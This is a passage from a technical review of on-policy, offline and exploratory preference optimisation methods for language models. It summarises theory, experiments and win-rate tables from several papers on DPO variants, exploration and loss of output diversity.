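ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. With $R=4$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C(R)=2{,}980$, the two expressions come to about 298,000 and 11,000. Both methods must pay for poor coverage at the start, but the offline learner pays again for every gain in precision.

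The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the judge's labels follow them too. The policy reweights the starting model using fixed features, whereas a real language model changes its features during training. A policy of this kind must be able to represent the target exactly, and the target's responses must vary in every direction in feature space. The proof also assumes that coverage improves in a regular way as the policy approaches the target.

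Each batch must also be large enough to guarantee that the next policy is better, and the size needed is roughly proportional to $C(R)$. Kim and colleagues suggest using more samples early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end for precision. Tajwar and colleagues found an advantage for small batches, but in a different setting. Their experiments make a few small updates on each batch and keep what the policy learned from earlier ones, whereas the theory fits a new policy to each batch from scratch.

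The lower bound applies to pairs sampled from the starting model. If the offline responses come from another model, the relevant coverage is that model's. Responses from an outside source that already gives the right kind of answer could therefore be better than the policy's own samples.

### A sampler that needs only two rounds

Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, to cover features that rarely vary in the policy's own samples.

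They build this distribution using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics concerned with choosing what to measure. For each prompt, they choose the response probabilities that minimise

$$\max_y\;(\phi_y-\bar\phi)^\top V^{-1}(\phi_y-\bar\phi),$$

where $\phi_y$ is the feature list of response $y$, and $\bar\phi$ and $V$ are the mean and covariance of the features under the chosen probabilities. The expression is large if some response has features that the distribution rarely includes. For one yes-or-no feature, it is 99 when 1% of samples have the feature and falls to its minimum of 1 when half of them do. A similar calculation determines how often to use each prompt.

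The first round then gives a rough estimate of the target that is reliable in every direction, so the resulting policy covers the target well. The second round refines the estimate with samples from that policy. Two rounds are enough in this setting. The number of pairs needed depends on the number of features and the desired precision, but no longer on the starting model's coverage.

The calculation requires a list of every possible response and its features, which no one has for a language model. A developer could approximate it by selecting from a large pool of generated responses, but the pool would miss any responses its source never produces. Kim and colleagues did not include this sampler in their main experiments.

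### Testing on-policy DPO

The summarisation experiment tested ordinary on-policy DPO. Pythia 1.4B generated two summaries per prompt in each of five rounds, and a larger Pythia reward model labelled them. The offline baseline trained five times on the pairs from the first round. Over five runs of each method, the on-policy model kept improving, while the offline model peaked early and then declined.

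The chat experiment trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 started at 32.0% and rose to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three passes over a fixed dataset. On TruthfulQA, however, training on the fixed dataset scored higher, 57.2 to 55.5.

In the summarisation experiment, the on-policy run had five times as many distinct pairs as the offline baseline, so its advantage may come partly from having more data. A closer test of the theory would train the offline baseline on five separate batches of responses from the starting model. Both runs would then have the same number of labels and differ only in the policy that generated the responses.

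### Coverage, quality and the order of the data

Tang and colleagues studied the cause of the gap between online and offline training on four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. They relabelled the public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a judge model of the same size as the policy, and this judge then labelled fresh samples from the policy. Neither method therefore had extra preference labels from the large model.

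Both used the same loss, called IPO:

$$\left(\beta h-\frac12\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Where DPO always rewards a larger margin $h$, IPO pulls it towards a fixed target, which is 5 when $\beta=0.1$.

Tang and colleagues compared policies trained online and offline at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a method can look better just by moving further from it. As the divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell under both methods. At the same divergence, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its best result was higher in all four tasks. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, so better tuning doesn't explain the online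 advantage.

They then tested whether coverage could explain the gap between online and offline training. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. This gave the new policy the same prompts, responses and labels, including samples from late in training, but it did little better than one trained on the original dataset. On Chatbot Arena, however, training on shuffled data came much closer to online training. Light shuffling did no harm in their tests, but more thorough shuffling lowered performance.

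This result is difficult to explain with Kim and colleagues' theory alone. In their simplified setting, the DPO loss on a given collection of pairs has a single minimum, so the order of the pairs makes no difference. But a neural network trained for a limited number of steps can end up with different weights depending on the order. Early in training, it may learn little from comparing two responses that it would almost never give.

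Coverage explained more in some other experiments. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with simple fine-tuning on the winning responses, training on shuffled data roughly matched online training. With IPO, the gap narrowed in two of three tasks as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The order of the data may therefore matter more for small models and contrastive losses.

To test the effect of response quality, they sampled both responses in each pair from a policy at the end of online training, relabelled the pairs with the 11-billion-parameter judge and trained the starting model on them offline. The win rate rose only slightly and stayed low. The responses were good but unlike what the starting model wrote, and the two in each pair may also have differed little because they came from the same well-trained policy.

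Further comparisons suggest that distance from the starting model was the larger problem. Pairing a response from partway through training with one from the end increased the contrast but didn't help much. Pairing a response from the partly trained policy with one from the starting model worked better, about as well as the original dataset. An offline dataset therefore seems to need at least one response per pair that resembles the policy's own.

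Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies but were worse at telling good responses from bad ones in the original pairs. They ranked about half of those pairs or fewer correctly, while offline policies ranked 60% to 70% correctly. A developer who selects checkpoints by their accuracy on held-out pairs could therefore reject the better model.

All these experiments used a simulated human judge and T5 models, which are small and old by current standards. Coverage and quality did not fully account for the gap in this setting, but the experiments don't show how large the gap would be for a recent model.

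### When the best responses are rare

Tajwar and colleagues argue that on-policy sampling matters most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference policy. They tested this by choosing rewards whose best responses were common or rare.

In their simplest experiment, a response was a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the exact reward was known. Updating on older samples slowed learning under both rewards, but much more when the best sequences were rare.

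They then trained language models on three tasks that rewarded a particular length:

| Task | Preferred responses | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible, which the starting model rarely writes | Faster improvement and shorter responses |
| Mode Length | Close to the dataset's average length, which the starting model often writes | Little difference |
| Skew Length | As short as possible, with 95% of the preference data cut to short lengths | The largest gain in speed |

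On-policy DPO gave the best results in the Min Length and Skew Length tasks, ahead of offline DPO, PPO and on-policy fine-tuning on good responses. In the Mode Length task, all the methods performed about equally well. Tajwar and colleagues explain that fresh samples reflect what the policy currently does, while training against rejected responses quickly makes the worse ones less likely. They caution that on-policy DPO won't always beat PPO.

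Length is an unusually simple target, because a model can gradually shorten its responses without producing new ideas. Tajwar and colleagues also trained Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences, and again found that samples drawn more recently from the model gave higher rewards. This result supports the general advantage of on-policy data, but the experiment didn't vary how rare the best responses were.

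A developer can estimate which case applies by drawing 50 responses to each of a few prompts and grouping them by idea, as in the check before labelling. If the responses the judge rates highest usually fall in the largest group, an older batch may work nearly as well as a new one. Redrawing can help more when they fall in small groups.

### When the policy's own samples are worse data

On-policy data can also work less well than existing responses. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds. In each round they used either new samples from the current policy or existing responses from UltraFeedback, and PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both. The models were Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that had not yet had preference training, and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). The table gives length-controlled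 win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| First round | Second round | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Existing | Existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing | On-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy | Existing | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

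In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from on-policy data as from existing data, while Zephyr gained only 0.4 times as much from on-policy data as from existing data. After one round on existing responses, Zephyr benefited far more from its own samples. Phi-2 always did better with existing responses, but the differences were small. A simple win rate of 5% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

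Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model rarely produces good responses and needs varied examples of what the judge prefers. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it can already produce good responses and benefits more from high-quality data.

To separate the effect of variety from that of the data's source, they trained Zephyr on a third dataset, written by Llama 3 8B Instruct. By their measures, its responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. At the start, the Llama responses raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback and 5.6 for Zephyr's own samples. After a round on UltraFeedback, the gains were 8.6 points from the Llama responses, 3.0 from UltraFeedback and 12.5 from Zephyr's own samples.

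These results fit the two stages, but variety may not have caused them. UltraFeedback's responses come from models of very different ability, so its pairs may also have had larger gaps in quality than pairs from Llama alone. An experiment that kept this gap constant would be a better test of whether variety helped.

### Testing which source to use

Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing between the two sources. For each prompt, the judge compares each of two responses from the current policy with each of two from the existing dataset. They recommend training on new samples if the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons, and on the existing data otherwise.

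Before the first round, the policy's responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. Zephyr's share rose to 66% after training on existing data, in line with its later gain from on-policy samples. Across these three models and two others, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, the test correctly identified the better source at 14 of 15 starting points with DPO, but in four of these cases the two sources gave scores less than a point apart.

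The exception was Zephyr after one on-policy round. Its responses won 58% of comparisons, but training on the existing data then added 8.5 points, while training on new samples added only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the new samples, which won only 46% of comparisons with the existing data once length was corrected for. Choosing by length-corrected win rate would therefore have correctly favoured the existing data.

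The test also failed badly once with SLiC-HF, another loss that contrasts chosen and rejected responses. After Llama had trained on existing data, its responses won 66% of comparisons, but a round of training on new samples cut its AlpacaEval score from 28.9% to 12.7%. Training can therefore be unstable even on the preferred source, though the same collapse did not occur with DPO.

The test that Sun and colleagues use to identify the model's stage measures which responses the judge prefers. Its result therefore depends on the judge and the existing dataset as well as the model. The same policy could be in the fine-tuning stage when compared with a weak dataset and in the injection stage when compared with a strong one.

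### What the disagreement turns on

The studies compare on-policy samples with different kinds of data. In their theory, Kim and colleagues compare them with more samples from the starting model. Tang and colleagues took their offline data from public datasets, but they had already fine-tuned the starting model on both responses in every pair, so the data was close to what that model would write. In both cases, the offline data included few responses outside the starting model's range. Sun and colleagues used responses from a pool of other models, some much stronger than Zephyr or Phi-2. Their results don't contradict Kim and colleagues' lower bound, which depends on the coverage of whichever model wrote the offline data.

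Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples help most when good responses are rare, whereas Sun and colleagues found that they help weak models least. This apparent conflict has a similar explanation. A model can move towards a short response, even one that may be rare, by comparing samples of slightly different lengths. But if a weak model's samples contain no useful step towards a good answer, drawing more of them doesn't provide one, though responses from a stronger model may.

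Zephyr did best when it trained first on outside responses and then on its own. This reached 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for outside data in both rounds and 19.2% for on-policy data in both. Llama did best with its own samples throughout. A developer can run the length-corrected comparison on a few hundred prompts before each round and switch sources when the result changes. Sun and colleagues leave gradual mixing to future work, but Pan and colleagues saw a gain from making only 10% of the data on-policy, which suggests the switch needn't happen all at once.

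## Searching on purpose for unfamiliar responses

Training on new samples from the current policy can't reward a response that never appears among them. If an excellent answer has a probability of one in a million, a developer needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of drawing it at least once.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call ordinary on-policy sampling *passive exploration*, because new kinds of response appear only by chance. They prove that online DPO can stall even when there are only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, some reference policy can keep online DPO at least 1/8 of a point short of the best achievable objective for

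$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. This is about 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$, 259 at 0.02 and 134,000 at 0.01. A small $\beta$ lets the optimal policy move far from the reference, so the best response can be one that the reference policy hardly ever gives.

How hard a rare response is to reach also depends on why it is rare. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between reaching a useful partial response and choosing the right next token from there. A response that depends on ten independent choices, each right 25% of the time, has a probability of about one in a million. Another response may be equally rare because the model writes its opening sentence only once in a million tries. In the first case, if judges prefer responses with more of these choices right, ordinary on-policy training can improve all ten together. Once each is right 80% of the time, the full response appears 11% of the time.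 In the second case, samples without the rare opening provide no such partial progress, so deliberate exploration is more useful there.

### Adding optimism to the DPO loss

A standard approach in reinforcement learning is to act on the most favourable estimate of the rewards that still fits the data. The policy earns a high reward if the estimate is right, and the next labels correct the estimate if it is wrong.

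Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, builds this into DPO with one extra term. In each round it does the following:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy.
2. Have a judge compare them, and add the pair to all the earlier ones.
3. Choose the next policy to minimise

$$\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{(i)}+\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde y^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)}),$$

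where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{(i)}$ is the DPO loss on pair $i$ and $\alpha\ge0$ sets the strength of the optimism.

The extra term lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy. To see why this is optimistic, rearrange the formula for the optimal policy:

$$\beta\log Z(x)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The left side is the best achievable value of the objective for prompt $x$. If a familiar response keeps the same reward but gets a lower probability, the best achievable value must be higher, which implies that another response is better.

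In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, two policies fitted the comparisons of A with B equally well, but one gave C 10% of the time and the other 91%. The average log-probability of samples from the reference policy is −1.00 under the first policy and −2.85 under the second. XPO's extra term favours the lower value, and therefore the policy that mostly gives C, while HyPO's penalty favours the other policy. Under XPO, most of the next pairs would compare C with A or B. If C kept losing, the policy that mostly gives C would no longer fit the data.

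Without new labels, nothing would correct the mistake. VPO, the method in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), therefore uses optimism for online data and pessimism for offline data. It fits a reward function to the labels while pushing the best value achievable under that reward up or down:

$$\max_r\;\big[\text{log-likelihood of the labels under } r\big]\;\pm\;\alpha\,V(r).$$

Here $V(r)$ is the highest value that any policy can reach on the KL-regularised objective with reward $r$. The plus sign gives optimism and the minus sign pessimism. Like DPO, VPO optimises the policy directly, without training a separate reward model.

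XPO's guarantee replaces the reference policy's coverage with a quantity called *coverability*:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi,\,x,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

$C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is the largest probability ratio under the best possible sampling distribution $\mu$. With two responses, sampling each half the time gives $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\le2$, even if the reference policy produces one of them once in a million samples. The number of comparisons needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective value is proportional to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$, apart from factors for the reward range and the number of candidate policies. For long responses, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ can still be very large unless the candidate policies are closely related.

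Xie and colleagues report that XPO can fail to explore properly at small $\beta$ if both responses are drawn from the current policy, even when the reference policy has good coverage. The theory allows the second response to come from a fixed source other than the reference policy, or from an earlier policy chosen at random.

The proof assumes that the set of candidate policies includes the best one, that no policy moves too far from the reference, and that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. The limit on movement matters because the extra term has no lower bound. When a reference response loses its comparison, both terms push its probability down, and the total loss can fall without limit as that probability approaches zero. The loss is also non-convex, so gradient descent may miss the minimum, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to be harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks.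 In their preliminary experiment, XPO matched DPO variants with passive or heuristic exploration while using substantially less preference data.

### A test of optimism on chat models

In *Self-Exploring Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) derived a similar loss and tested it against a carefully tuned iterative version of DPO. They split the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback into three parts, one for each round. For every prompt, the current SELM model generated one new response. PairRM ranked it with the two existing responses, and the best and worst of the three became the training pair. The loss was the DPO loss plus $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the new response. Each round's model became the reference policy for the next round.

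If the new response ranks best, the DPO term raises its probability while the optimism term lowers it. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO initially pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a weight of 0.05, so an $\alpha$ of 0.0001 would offset only 0.2% of that push. Zhang and colleagues found that SELM behaved much like ordinary iterative DPO at this $\alpha$, and that large values made it less effective.

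SELM was run with the batch size, learning rate and other settings that a grid search had selected for DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, iterative DPO | 8.0% | 20.5% | 22.1% | 22.2% |
| Zephyr 7B, SELM | 8.0% | 20.5% | 21.8% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, iterative DPO | 22.9% | 30.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
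| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SELM | 22.9% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 34.7% |

After two rounds, SELM was no better overall than iterative DPO. After the third, it led by 2.1 points with Zephyr and 1.5 points with Llama, although its lead over Llama's best DPO round was only 0.8 points. In direct comparisons, the Zephyr model trained with SELM also beat one trained by iterative DPO on twice as much data. Average scores on six academic benchmarks differed by half a point or less.

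These results are better evidence that the loss works than that the explanation for it is correct. Zhang and colleagues show that a larger $\alpha$ shifted responses towards higher PairRM scores, but PairRM also supplied the training labels. A higher score doesn't show that the model found responses it had rarely given before.

### Keeping several estimates of the reward

Another family of methods tries to estimate which rewards are still uncertain. The developer trains several reward models that differ in their starting weights or data, and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Suppose three of them score two candidates as follows:

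| Candidate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Mean plus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.87 | 1.44 |

Choosing by the mean always picks A, so it never tests whether B is worth 1.6, while choosing by the mean plus one standard deviation picks B. *Thompson sampling* picks one reward model at random and uses the candidate it scores highest, so it chooses B a third of the time.

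Preference data needs two responses, so *double Thompson sampling* repeats the choice:

1. Sample a pool of candidates from the language model.
2. Pick a reward model at random and take its highest-scoring candidate.
3. Pick a reward model again and take its highest-scoring candidate, repeating this step if it is the same response.
4. Ask a judge to compare the two, and update the reward models with the label.

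Exploration decreases as labels accumulate. If the three models start equally plausible and B loses to A once, updating with the Bradley-Terry probabilities lowers the weight on the 1.6 estimate from 33% to 22%. After three losses in a row, the weight is 8%, so Thompson sampling has an 8% chance of choosing B. The mean-plus-one-standard-deviation rule would still choose B after two losses but switch to A after the third.

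Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) used reward-model ensembles in this way. Their approach improves the reward models but doesn't update the language model, as Xie and colleagues point out. SEA (Sample-Efficient Alignment, 2024) also uses Thompson sampling, but it trains the language model too. Fitting several reward models takes more compute, which Zhang and colleagues avoid by not estimating uncertainty explicitly.

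Reward uncertainty can guide the choice of which candidates to label, but only among responses already in the pool. If a response has a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled, a pool of 100 has about a 0.01% chance of containing it. Choosing carefully within the pool may also bring little benefit, since *Random Is Hard to Beat* found that active selection rarely improved much on random selection in online DPO.

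### Drawing the two responses from different distributions

A developer can also leave the DPO loss unchanged and vary how each pair is drawn. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, show that this affects how quickly DPO learns the reward differences. For responses $y$ and $y'$, they measure the error

$$\delta(y,y')=r(y)-r(y')-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\pi_\theta(y')},$$

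which is zero when the policy's implicit rewards have the correct gap.

When the set of responses is small, gradients are exact and rewards lie between 0 and 1, uniform sampling guarantees an error of at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ updates. With a mixed sampler, the limit is $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five updates, the limit is about 0.07 for uniform sampling and about 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler.

The mixed sampler helps because the DPO gradient is weaker for pairs with a large reward gap, where changing the gap barely affects the predicted preference. Shi and colleagues compensate by drawing such pairs more often. They don't know the true rewards, so they use the policy's implicit rewards.

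For language models, they mix two kinds of pair. In one, both responses come from the current policy. In the other, they come from

$$\pi_1\propto\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\pi_2\propto\pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}.$$

The first distribution exaggerates the changes made by training, while the second lies between the policy and the reference. The software approximates each distribution by combining the two models' scores for every next token, a technique called *logit mixing*.

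Suppose 5% of the model's explanations of why the sky is blue suggested an experiment before training, and 20% do now. If we treat all explanations with an experiment as one response and all others as another, $\pi_1$ includes an experiment 35% of the time and $\pi_2$ 10%. When one response comes from each of these policies, about 38% of pairs contain one explanation with an experiment and one without, compared with 32% when both responses come from the current policy.

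This sampler amplifies existing differences between the policy and the reference. If both give a response once in a million tries, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ also give it about that often. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis neglects exploration, which matters when the number of possible responses is large.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with safety prompts and a 3-billion-parameter Llama-style model with general prompts. Each run had three rounds of 10,000 prompts, with one labelled pair per prompt, for a total of about 30,000 labels. The table gives win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts, with the standard deviation across three seeds.

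| Source of the two responses | Safety prompts, 7B | General prompts, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 79.0% ± 0.9 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
| One from each | 78.7% ± 0.2 | 82.1% ± 1.3 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% ± 0.8 | 84.4% ± 1.7 |

The paper's headline gains of 7.4 and 5.4 points are over sampling from the reference policy. Over on-policy DPO, the gains are 2.4 and 0.9 points, and the 0.9-point gain is within the variation across seeds. Drawing one response from each policy, as XPO does, gave no consistent benefit without XPO's optimism term.

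The same reward model labelled the pairs and measured the win rates, so the results don't show whether people would prefer the responses. The experiments also departed from the theory's formula for mixing the two kinds of pair. They used 70% special pairs for the safety prompts instead of 96%, and 100% for the general ones instead of 61%.

### Exploration through mutual information

Exploration can also mean learning to give clearly different responses to people with different priorities. Some models take a set of weights as part of the prompt, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. If such a model answers similarly whatever the weights, its samples show little about the trade-offs between these goals.

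Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, address this by increasing the mutual information between the response $Y$ and the weights $W$ for a given prompt $X$:

$$I(Y;W\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid W,X).$$

The first entropy measures the variety of responses across all weights, and the second measures the variety that remains once the weights are fixed. Suppose there are two equally likely settings of the weights and two possible responses. If both settings give the same mix of responses, the mutual information is zero. If one gives an 80–20 split and the other a 20–80 split, it is 0.28 bits. If each setting always gives its own response, it is 1 bit.

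Their method, MI-EPO, draws two settings of the weights, $w^+$ and $w^-$, and generates two responses under $w^+$. Reward models score the responses on each goal, and the DPO losses for the separate goals are added together according to $w^+$. For each response, the method also adds

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta_w\,\ell(y,w^+)-\beta_w\,\ell(y,w^-)\big),\qquad \ell(y,w)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,w)}.$$

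Training treats $\ell(y,w^+)$ as fixed in this term, so the term only makes the response less likely under the other weights. It needs no extra preference labels.

With $\beta_w=0$, the method becomes its main baseline, MO-ODPO, so comparing the two directly tests the added term. Xie, Ban and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on 8,000 examples for helpfulness and harmlessness. Hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs a model covers, rose from 1.54 to 2.70. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 1.68 to 1.98 with two goals and from 3.12 to 5.84 with humour as a third. The results don't include a range across repeated runs, and the test scores came from reward models.

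Within each setting of the weights, the rewards became less spread out. MI-EPO separates the responses to different requests, but a developer who samples repeatedly with the same weights may therefore get less variety. The experiments don't test whether MI-EPO finds good responses that the starting model almost never gives.

### The limit set by the starting model

Foster and colleagues (2025) argue that exploration can't fully make up for a starting model with poor coverage. As Kim and colleagues describe the theorem, any learner that starts from the reference policy needs, in the worst case, a number of samples roughly equal to the coverage coefficient of the best policy. The proof uses two responses, one of which the reference policy almost never gives. If that rare response is the better one and has a probability of one in a million, the learner needs on the order of a million samples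 to see it.

This appears to contradict XPO's guarantee, under which two responses are easy to explore however rare one of them is. The two results are compatible if they measure different quantities. XPO's guarantee concerns the number of labelled comparisons and assumes that each round can find the exact minimum of the loss. With a list of two responses, a program can find the minimum by raising the probability of the one it has not yet tried. A language model has no such list, so its training software computes gradients from responses the model has sampled. XPO's extra term only lowers the probability of familiar responses, and any increase in the probability of a particular unseen response depends on the parameters it shares with the familiar ones.

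Exploration can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but the developer still has to find responses to label. If those responses are very rare, it may be better to get candidates another way, for example by asking the model for a varied set or using another model's answers.

### How much exploration adds to on-policy training

Kim and colleagues argue that plain on-policy DPO already improves its own coverage. They object that exploration methods often require complex objectives that are impractical to optimise, and that theories of exploration don't explain why switching to on-policy data helps so much by itself.

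The experiments support them on the size of the gains. Iterative DPO achieved 87% of SELM's total improvement in AlpacaEval score for both Zephyr and Llama. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the mixed sampler improved on reference-policy sampling, and drawing both responses from the current policy gave about two-thirds of that gain on safety prompts and five-sixths on general prompts.

SELM comes closest to testing against a well-tuned baseline with equal resources, because it uses the same data and number of rounds as its baseline and almost no extra computation. But the baseline isn't purely on-policy, because each training pair could include existing UltraFeedback responses. SELM also had an extra setting, $\alpha$, to tune. Shi and colleagues used a purely on-policy baseline and the same number of labels, but didn't tune the methods extensively. Their mixed sampler also has to run two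 models to generate each token. MI-EPO isolates the effect of its added loss, but on a different goal.

None of these comparisons shows what happens when the best response is extremely rare. Kim and colleagues' theory doesn't guarantee that plain on-policy training will find such a response, because it requires a first batch that is large enough given the starting model's coverage. The two sides disagree more about how often such cases occur than about what happens in them. A developer could test the effect of rarity by choosing prompts with known good answers, estimating how often the starting model gives them, and comparing the methods separately on common and rare answers.

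### When exploration finds the judge's mistakes

Optimism relies on labels to correct its errors, which doesn't work if the judge makes the same error. In the A, B and C example, suppose C is really one point worse than A, but a reward model scores it three points better. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives C 5% of the time under the true rewards and 75% of the time under the reward model's scores. Further exploration produces more labels that favour C, and the policy becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

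A reward model is especially likely to score unfamiliar text wrongly, because it was trained on few similar examples. Searching for the highest scores also selects for overestimates. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on labels from one AI judge can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour, and Tang and colleagues saw online training exploit a slight preference for one position in the pair.

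Using several reward models helps only if they make different mistakes. If all three models in the earlier table overrated long answers and scored B at 1.6, every selection rule would choose B.

To check whether the judge is reliable on unfamiliar responses, a developer can sort new responses by their probability under the reference policy and have people relabel a sample from each part of the range. If the judge agrees with people on likely responses but not on unlikely ones, its scores are not yet reliable enough to guide exploration. The human labels can help retrain the judge before the next round.

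Using uncertainty differently when collecting labels and when training on scores also helps. The mean plus one standard deviation is a reasonable score for choosing which responses people check, and it gives B 1.44 in the earlier example. The mean minus one standard deviation is safer for training without a human check. It gives B 0.29, well below A's 1.00, so the policy isn't rewarded for a response that may have a high mean only because one reward model overrated it.

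## Keeping later rounds from narrowing

Each round of preference training makes the preferred responses more common, so the next set of candidates has fewer distinct responses to compare. A developer who samples new candidates from the trained model can lose good responses that the starting model gave.

### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a prompt has two good responses, A and B. The policy gives each half the time, and A's reward is 0.2 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge prefers A only 55% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.2/0.1}\approx7.4$, so the trained policy gives A 88% of the time. If that policy becomes the reference for the next round, the odds grow by the same factor again and A's share reaches 98%.

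| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of response A | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Chance that four samples are all the same response | 12.5% | 60% | 93% |
| Random pairs that contain both A and B | 50% | 21% | 4% |
| Average reward, counting B as 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The second round adds only 0.02 to the average reward but removes most of the remaining comparisons between A and B. If the judge was wrong to prefer A, a better judge in the third round would then have few pairs that could correct the error.

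Keeping the starting model as the reference, as Kim and colleagues recommend, would hold the optimal rate of A at 88%, but the second candidate set would still come from the policy that gives A 88% of the time.

### Which stage removes the variety

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which most models go through before preference training, can also narrow their responses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think models lost most of their diversity in supervised fine-tuning, and the Instruct models in DPO. DPO had little diversity left to remove from the Think models, so a small drop at that stage doesn't show that DPO is harmless. On three maths and coding tasks, DPO slightly raised the Think models' diversity. A third line, which skipped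 supervised fine-tuning and DPO, kept a median of 94% of the base model's diversity after reinforcement learning.

In the Tülu 3 checkpoints described earlier, supervised fine-tuning accounted for about 25 of the 35 points of diversity lost between the base model and the end of DPO. A developer who measures diversity only before and after DPO can miss most of the loss.

In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training on one narrow task. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. They drew 10,000 outputs from each trained model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid outputs. With training data collected once, the average was 17.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 20.4% after DPO. With data redrawn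 throughout training, it was 17.1% after supervised fine-tuning but 8.5% after DPO.

The original model scored 24.1%, but this comparison is misleading because only 46% of its outputs were valid, and the share of different values tends to fall as the number of valid outputs grows. In counts, the original model gave about 1,100 different values per attribute, the offline DPO model about 2,000 and the online DPO model about 850. The narrowing is clear for online DPO but not for offline DPO. Online training also more closely resembles a loop with many rounds, although this run used the same prompt throughout, which probably exaggerates the narrowing.

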